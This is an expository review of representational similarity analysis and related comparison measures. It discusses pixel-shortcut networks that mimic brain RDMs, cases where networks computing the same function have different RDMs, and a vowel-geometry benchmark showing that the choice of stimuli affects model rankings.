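Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, built systems that relied on different features of the stimuli but still had similar RDMs. In their main demonstration, they trained one image-recognition network on ordinary photographs from ten categories and others on the same photographs with one added pixel, whose position revealed the category. The networks trained with the added pixel classified the images perfectly when it was present and performed near chance without it, so they had learned to rely on it.

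In one version, the researchers placed the pixels for two categories close together if the ordinary network responded to those categories similarly. When the test images contained the pixels, the RDM of the network trained on this version matched the ordinary network's almost as well as another ordinary network's would. The match was much weaker when the pixel positions had no such relationship to the ordinary network's responses. When the test images had no added pixels, the match was weak for all the networks trained with them.

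They then repeated the experiment with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, using a small white patch instead of a pixel. When the positions of the patches mirrored the distances between categories in the monkeys' RDM, a network that relied on the patches matched that RDM as well as a network trained on natural images did.

To address the objection that real images are unlikely to contain a cue arranged to fit an RDM, Dujmović and colleagues ran another test with the 92 images from the monkey and human study, this time placing the pixels without brain data. They put the pixels for animate categories near each other and far from those for inanimate ones, and kept the pixels for faces close together. The pixel network then matched the human RDM as well as an ordinary network did, and scored significantly lower when the pixels were placed at random. Color, texture and shape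 may all follow the same category structure in natural images, so a network that used one of them could resemble a brain region that used another.

### Whether another comparator would have exposed the difference

In a simpler simulation by Dujmović and colleagues, the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations all failed to reliably distinguish two different systems. One system's similarities depended on the straight-line distance between two-dimensional stimuli, and the other's on the angle between them. The stimuli formed two clusters. When the clusters were centered at (1, 8) and (8, 1), they were far apart by both measures, and all three correlations between the systems were high. When the centers were at (1, 1) and (8, 8), the straight-line distance between them was the same but the angle was zero, and all three correlations were low.

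The same thing happens with a system that responds only to an object's size and another that responds only to its brightness. Suppose that three objects have sizes 1, 2 and 4:

| Brightness of the objects | Size RDM | Brightness RDM | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | 1, 3, 2 | 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 4, 1 | 1, 3, 2 | 2, 1, 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.33 | 0.79 |

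With the first set of objects, the RDMs are identical, so every comparator gives a perfect score. Only objects whose size and brightness vary separately can reveal the difference.

In the pixel experiments the RDMs were similar but not identical, so another measure might have given a lower score. Dujmović and colleagues used Spearman's correlation both to choose the positions of the pixels and to compare the networks. The positions therefore had to match only the order of the distances, not their sizes, and Pearson's correlation or cosine might have detected a mismatch in the sizes. But the researchers could have used either of those measures to choose the positions instead.

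RSA's success in the ReSi test with marks fits this explanation. Klabunde and colleagues placed the marks at random in the test images, so a mark was no longer tied to a particular category. Networks that relied on the marks then had different RDMs from those that relied on the objects, and RSA separated the vision networks perfectly.

### Replies and partial remedies

In *Use case determines the validity of neural systems comparisons*, Grant, Cheung and colleagues (2024) describe the work of Dujmović and colleagues as one of several "isolated counterexamples" and say it leaves unclear how far the problem extends to other methods. Dujmović and colleagues note that their results don't show whether such cues explain any published match between networks and brains. They still consider RSA useful for testing RDMs derived from a specific hypothesis.

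Correlated features don't always mislead RSA. An earlier paper, *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), trained networks to recognize one feature of an image, such as shape, while another, such as texture, was correlated with it. The RSA scores depended most on the feature that the networks had learned to recognize, even when the correlation was fairly strong. However, the second feature had not been designed to reproduce the same RDM.

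One can also argue that similar RDMs are all that matters, because a representation consists of the relations among its parts. On this view, a system that uses size and one that uses brightness represent the first three objects in the same way. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the conclusion would still change with the stimuli, and that researchers usually want to know which features a system uses. A philosophical paper, *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (2024), adds that different similarity measures within RSA identify different mechanisms, and that nothing determines which is relevant to recognizing objects.

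A statistical correction can help if the analyst knows what to correct for. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) adjusts for similarities among the inputs. Before the adjustment, the CKA between two untrained networks with random weights was 0.99, higher than the CKA between a trained network and its fine-tuned version. After it, the random networks' score fell to 0.43, well below that of the related pair. This correction would probably not have exposed the pixel networks, since one pixel hardly affects the overall similarity of two photographs.

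Dujmović and colleagues recommend testing systems on more varied stimuli and running experiments that change one feature at a time. In their later workshop paper, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024), they again call for images that researchers manipulate for a theoretical reason.

### Networks that do the same thing with different RDMs

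Networks that have learned different tasks can also have similar RDMs. Grant and colleagues used mathematical analysis and simulations to study how networks learn with different numbers of units and sizes of initial random weights. Networks that had learned the same task could have similar or different RDMs, depending on their initial weights. Wide networks that had learned different tasks had different RDMs if the initial weights were small, but similar ones if the weights were large. A wide network with large initial weights can learn a task while hardly changing its hidden layer, so its RDM mostly reflects the inputs.

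The choice of initial weights can therefore reverse the conclusion about which networks are alike. Grant and colleagues write that the choice of comparison method, in which they include the similarity measure, can also reverse it. But the reversals they report all come from changing the networks while using RSA, so those results are not evidence that replacing Pearson's correlation with Spearman's would reverse a conclusion.

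*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) explains mathematically why networks that compute the same function can have different RDMs. Suppose that two hidden units respond to three inputs with (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), so the distances between these responses are 1, 2 and 2.24. If the first unit responds four times as strongly and the next layer gives it a quarter of the weight, the output stays the same, but the distances become 4, 2 and 4.47. This reverses the order of the first two distances, so even the rank correlations between the RDMs fall below 1.

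In a network with two linear layers, one can apply any invertible linear transformation to the hidden layer and undo it in the next. Only some of these transformations, such as rotations, leave the RDM unchanged. Braun and colleagues showed how much freedom this allows by rearranging a digit-recognition network's responses to 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing its classifications of the training images.

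But the training data fully determine a linear network's RDM if its hidden responses and output weights are both as small as possible. The output of such networks is also least affected by random noise in the weights. In the simulations, RSA scores between these networks stayed constant, whereas scores involving unconstrained networks fluctuated unpredictably. Linear prediction didn't solve the problem, because its scores depended more on the type of solution than on whether two networks computed the same function.

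Training can also give some features much more influence on an RDM than others. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes two networks that calculate whether a sum is odd or even from different sets of inputs. In RSA, they were less similar to each other than to a network that computed only simple linear features. Using cosine as the pattern distance gave similar results.

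The RDM can change even if the only difference between two networks is which stimuli their units prefer. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, analyze four units that respond to directions around a circle, with preferred directions 90 degrees apart. Turning all the preferred directions by the same angle doesn't reduce the information in the responses, since a suitable linear readout can still recover every direction. But it does change the squared distances between four test directions:

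| Preferred directions | Test directions 90 degrees apart | Opposite test directions |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the test directions | 2 | 2 |
| Turned by 45 degrees | 1 | 2 |

The choice of measure makes a large difference here. The cosine between the two RDMs is 0.94, which suggests close agreement, but Pearson's correlation is undefined because all the distances in the first RDM are equal.

The effect shrinks as more units cover the circle. The cosine between the responses to two neighboring test directions can vary by 0.5 with four units, but by only about 0.025 with 16 equally broad ones. A large network can still show the effect, though, because in some simulations training left 15 units with only four distinct preferred directions. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also trained 1,000 networks to reconstruct rotated versions of a single handwritten character. Among networks with the same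 number of active units, the CKA between two networks fell as the misalignment between their preferred rotations grew (a correlation of −0.91), while reconstruction accuracy had no clear relationship with the preferred rotations.

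## A test against known vowel geometry

In the comparisons between neural networks, researchers knew how two networks differed but not always how the difference should affect their RDMs. Vowels are a partial exception, because phoneticians can measure how a language's vowels are arranged without using a neural network. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) used this arrangement to score 27 representations of speech in 15 languages. They conclude that the choice of vowels to compare matters more than the choice of similarity measure.

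### Vowels as a reference

The vocal tract strengthens some frequencies in the voice, depending on its shape. Its two lowest resonances, the first and second formants, largely determine which vowel a listener hears. The first depends mainly on the height of the tongue and the second on how far back the tongue is. The two formants give each vowel a position on a plane, and the distances between the vowels make up an RDM.

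Khaous and Wisniewski used software to locate the vowels in recordings of people reading sentences aloud and to measure their formants. Each vowel category was one condition, and the number of categories ranged from 5 in Spanish to 28 in English. For the reference RDM, they took the median formants of each category, converted them to a scale based on human hearing, standardized them, and calculated Euclidean distances. For each model, they averaged the activity patterns for each category and calculated cosine distances. They compared the two RDMs using Spearman's correlation.

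A score from such a comparison is hard to interpret on its own. *Phone and speaker spatial organization in self-supervised speech representations*, for instance, a 2023 paper on similar models, gives an example with a linear CKA of 0.5 between formants and a layer of the speech model WavLM, but is 0.5 high or low? Khaous and Wisniewski added reference points at both ends of the scale:

| Representation | Number | Median score |
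|---|---|---|
| The reference compared with itself | 1 | 0.99997 |
| Pretrained speech and audio models | 8 | 0.900 |
| Spectral features, calculated without learning | 3 | 0.854 |
| Neural audio codecs, which compress sound | 4 | 0.842 |
| The first four formants | 1 | 0.757 |
| Networks with random weights | 9 | 0.502 |
| An image model given pictures of the sound, at two frame rates | 2 | 0.330 |

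The random networks score about 0.498 below perfect recovery. The pretrained models score 0.0467 above the spectral features, which is 9.4% of the gap between the random networks and perfect recovery.

A low score does not necessarily mean that a representation lacks information. The first four formants include both formants that define the reference, yet they score below the codecs. The two extra formants, the scaling of all four and the use of cosine distance could each have changed the RDM.

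The reference also can't show which similarity measure is right, because it specifies where the vowels should be but not which errors in a model's RDM should count most. Khaous and Wisniewski note that researchers could use their method to test which measure best recovers a known geometry, but they did not run this test themselves.

### How far the measures agree

Khaous and Wisniewski ranked the representations with RSA, linear CKA and Procrustes, then calculated the rank correlation between each pair of rankings:

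| Measures | All 27 representations | 16 trained, spectral and formant representations | The same 16, English only |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA and linear CKA | 0.969 | 0.868 | 0.856 |
| RSA and Procrustes | 0.967 | 0.909 | 0.635 |
| Linear CKA and Procrustes | 0.944 | 0.779 | 0.785 |

The first column overstates how interchangeable the measures are because it includes the random networks and the image model, which are easy to tell apart from the rest. Two measures that both placed these 11 representations below the other 16 but agreed on nothing else would still have an average Spearman correlation of 0.73. The second column is more relevant to researchers choosing between serious candidates. Among those 16, linear CKA ranked a codec and a model trained on music higher than RSA did, and a supervised speech model lower.

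The pretrained models scored higher than the spectral features on all three measures. Each measure's scale ran from random networks to perfect recovery, and the lead was 9.4% of that scale for RSA, 8.7% for linear CKA and 6.7% for Procrustes.

These comparisons are between families of methods. Khaous and Wisniewski vary the pattern distance in RSA, but every RSA score in the paper and its appendices uses Spearman's correlation to compare RDMs. The study therefore does not test Pearson's or Kendall's as RDM comparators.

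The researchers tested whether the RSA and CKA results changed at significantly different rates as the number of vowel categories increased. They ran the test in five configurations, which differed in how many dimensions they kept and whether they left out sets of fewer than 11 vowels. In four of the five, switching the pattern distance between Euclidean and cosine changed whether the difference was significant. Two configurations showed a significant difference only with cosine distance, and two others only with Euclidean distance.

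The ranking of the 27 representations was more stable, with a correlation of 0.929 between the rankings under the two distances. But the pretrained models' lead over the spectral features became 1.77 times as large when cosine distance replaced Euclidean distance in the reference RDM. This switch changes the reference substantially because standardizing the formants puts the average vowel at zero, and cosine distance uses only a vowel's direction from that point.

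### What changes when the vowels change

To test the choice of conditions, Khaous and Wisniewski drew random sets from the 28 English vowel categories, 500 for each size of set. They calculated how far HuBERT Large, a pretrained speech model, was ahead of a set of 40 spectral features. The last column below estimates how often the spectral features would win if these gaps were normally distributed:

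| Vowel categories | Average gap | Standard deviation across sets | Estimated share of sets favoring the spectral features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.144 | 35% |
| 7 | 0.054 | 0.082 | 26% |
| 12 | 0.059 | 0.047 | 10% |
| 15 | 0.058 | 0.037 | 6% |
| 20 | 0.058 | 0.023 | 1% |
| 28 | 0.059 | | |

The gaps from two random sets of five vowels differed by 0.146 on average, more than two and a half times the 0.0545 effect they were meant to measure. Two analysts who chose different vowels could therefore easily disagree about which representation was better.

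Khaous and Wisniewski write that the number of categories has no measurable effect. This is true of the average gap, but the standard deviation is six times as large with 5 categories as with 20, so a single result is much less reliable with 5. Results from entirely different sets of 20 vowels would probably vary more than the figure for 20 suggests, because two sets of 20 drawn from the same 28 vowels have about half their distances in common, compared with about 3% for two sets of 5.

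Random sets may include combinations no analyst would choose. When the researchers kept only sets about as spread out as the vowels of real languages, the standard deviation for five categories fell from 0.144 to 0.113, still twice the average gap. Four statistics describing how well a set covered the vowel space explained only about 10% of the variance in the gap, so the researchers recommend that papers list every category.

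Analysts also have to decide how finely to divide the vowels. Merging the 28 English categories into 12 raised scores by an average of 0.12 for the six weakest representations but only 0.03 for the six strongest. HuBERT's lead over its random-weight versions fell from 0.317 to 0.224. One possible reason is that the strongest representations already scored close to the maximum.

The results can also depend on which recordings are included. Researchers often discard very short vowels because their formants are hard to measure. In Polish, the only language where the spectral features were ahead, raising the minimum vowel length from 0 to 100 milliseconds reduced their lead from 0.047 to 0.002.

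The choice of layer also affects the comparison, because a network with 25 layers has 25 chances to score well and a set of spectral features has only one. Khaous and Wisniewski estimate that reporting each model's best layer accounts for 46% of the typical margin over the spectral features. They found a similar problem with images of simple shapes, whose true arrangement is known exactly. The vision network ResNet-50 scored 0.731 at its best layer, ahead of raw pixels at 0.693, but only 0.605 when all the networks were compared at the same relative depth. That depth may not suit every network, so the lower score isn't necessarily fairer.

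### The coarse steps of rank correlations

Rank correlations are also limited when there are few conditions, because they can take only certain values. Without ties, the squared rank differences in Spearman's formula always add up to an even number, so their sum can change by no less than 2. A change of 2 shifts the correlation between two RDMs with m distances each by 12/(m³ − m). Reversing one comparison turns a concordant pair into a discordant one, which changes Kendall's correlation by 4/(m(m − 1)).

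| Conditions | Distances | Spearman step | Kendall step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.057 | 0.133 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.012 | 0.044 |
| 7 | 21 | 0.0013 | 0.0095 |
| 12 | 66 | 0.00004 | 0.0009 |
| 28 | 378 | 0.0000002 | 0.00003 |

This is why the scores 0.943, 0.886 and 0.829 keep appearing in examples with four conditions. They are the first three steps below 1.

In Spanish, which has five vowel categories, four models had exactly the same score. The reliability of the Spanish reference RDM was exactly 1, because the ten distances had the same order in both halves of the recordings. Neither result shows that the underlying values were identical.

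The steps for five conditions are small compared with the gap of 0.0545, but a single misordering can move a score by several steps. If a model swaps the third and fifth of the ten distances and ranks the rest correctly, its Spearman correlation falls by 0.048, almost the whole gap. Pearson's correlation and cosine similarity can take any value in their range, so they can separate models that tie on ranks, but their finer scale does not make the same ten distances more informative.

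Ranks can also depend on rounding. In some layers, the smallest cosine distances were around 0.000001, so small that rounding error determined their order. Recalculating with higher precision changed one layer's score from 0.794 to 0.891, although the scores that Khaous and Wisniewski report changed by at most 0.0066. These rounding errors would hardly affect Pearson's correlation if the other distances in the RDM were much larger than the smallest ones.

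### Does the choice of conditions matter more than the measure?

Khaous and Wisniewski put their analysis choices on a common scale by calculating how far each one moved the pretrained models' lead over the spectral features:

| Choice | Change, as % of the scale | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Which 14 English vowels to include | 10.7 | 9.5 to 12.1 |
| Minimum vowel length | 8.6 | −4.1 to 21.1 |
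| 28 or 12 English categories | 8.3 | −7.9 to 16.6 |
| Euclidean or cosine distance in the reference | 7.2 | −5.4 to 16.5 |
| Best layer or a fixed relative depth | −4.9 | −12.0 to −0.8 |
| 2 or 10 dimensions | −4.2 | −18.5 to 8.5 |
| Mean or median patterns | 0.8 | −2.5 to 4.0 |

Khaous and Wisniewski conclude that only the choice of vowels stands apart from the rest. The table doesn't support this well, because several of the other intervals extend beyond 12.1. Also, the first row gives the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the random sets, which can't be negative, while most of the other rows give average changes across languages, where increases and decreases can cancel out. Using the standard deviation across sets instead gives 8.7%, almost the same as for the minimum vowel length. The first row's interval is narrow because it comes from drawing 500 sets in a single language,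 and Khaous and Wisniewski caution that it isn't comparable with intervals across 15 languages.

For someone choosing between models, the ranking matters more than the size of the gap. Here the results depend on the number of vowels:

| What changes, in English | Correlation between rankings of all 27 | Correlation between rankings of the 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Which 20 vowels to include | 0.969 | 0.921 |
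| Which 14 vowels to include | 0.926 | 0.838 |
| Which 5 vowels to include | 0.539 | 0.313 |
| RSA or Procrustes | 0.872 | 0.635 |

Switching from RSA to Procrustes changed the ranking more than choosing different vowels did when the set had 14 or 20 vowels, but less when it had five. The paper's title is therefore too strong as a claim about rankings, and Khaous and Wisniewski partly acknowledge this by limiting the claim to small sets. Their comparison also uses the pair of measures that agreed least in English. RSA and linear CKA had a correlation of 0.856 among the 16, so switching between them changed the ranking about as much as choosing a different set of 14 vowels.

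The paper also concludes that rankings of models are robust to these choices but rankings of languages are not. Rankings of models before and after a change of distance convention correlated at 0.929, while rankings of languages by their typical score correlated at only 0.432. But the ranking of models again includes the random networks and the image model, which are easy to rank, and the paper doesn't give the correlation for the other 16 models alone. Claims that a model represents one language better than another do look fragile, but there is weaker evidence that models with similar scores keep their order.

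### Evidence from images and faces

The vowel results for different sets of conditions come only from English, but other studies have found that conclusions depend on the stimuli. Schütt and colleagues simulated two models that were equally good across 1,000 conditions, then gave each experiment a small sample of those conditions. Tests that accounted only for variation between subjects wrongly found a difference between the models in up to 60% of experiments with 40 subjects. Adding subjects made the problem worse, because it gave a more precise estimate of a difference that existed only in that sample of conditions. Resampling the conditions as well kept the error rate below 5%.

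That method suits images drawn from a large population better than vowels. It estimates the uncertainty accurately with about 40 or more conditions but overestimates it with fewer. If a study includes all five vowels of a language, there are no others to generalize to, although the analyst still has to decide how to divide them.

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared 64 vision models on 23 sets of images, using linear CKA to measure the similarity between every pair of models on each set. The scores from one set had an average correlation of 0.756 with those from another, so the similarities between models were only partly consistent across sets. RSA with Spearman's correlation gave the same overall pattern.

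In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) got more mixed results with networks trained to resist tiny, deceptive changes to images. On ImageNet, more resistant networks were more alike according to all four similarity measures tested. On two other image sets, only a measure based on nearest neighbors still showed a significant relationship. The networks had also been trained on the different image sets, so the test images may not be the only cause of the difference.

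*Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* is the clearest case of the best network changing with the stimuli while the comparator stayed the same. It used Spearman's correlation to compare six networks with the judgments of 864 people. No network was significantly better than another on randomly chosen, front-facing synthetic faces, but faces selected to make the networks disagree revealed clear differences. On synthetic faces seen from varied angles, one of the two best networks had learned to infer the shape, texture and lighting behind an image. On photorealistic faces, the best network had learned to identify people in photographs. The order of the networks stayed largely the same within each type of face.

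Brain research has a similar problem with the 92 images that Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed to monkeys and humans. Grootswagers and Robinson (2021), in *Overfitting the Literature to One Set of Stimuli and Data*, counted more than 35 papers that reused these images or recordings of responses to them. Many of the animate images contain faces, which look alike, so the strong division between animate and inanimate objects may partly reflect simple visual features.
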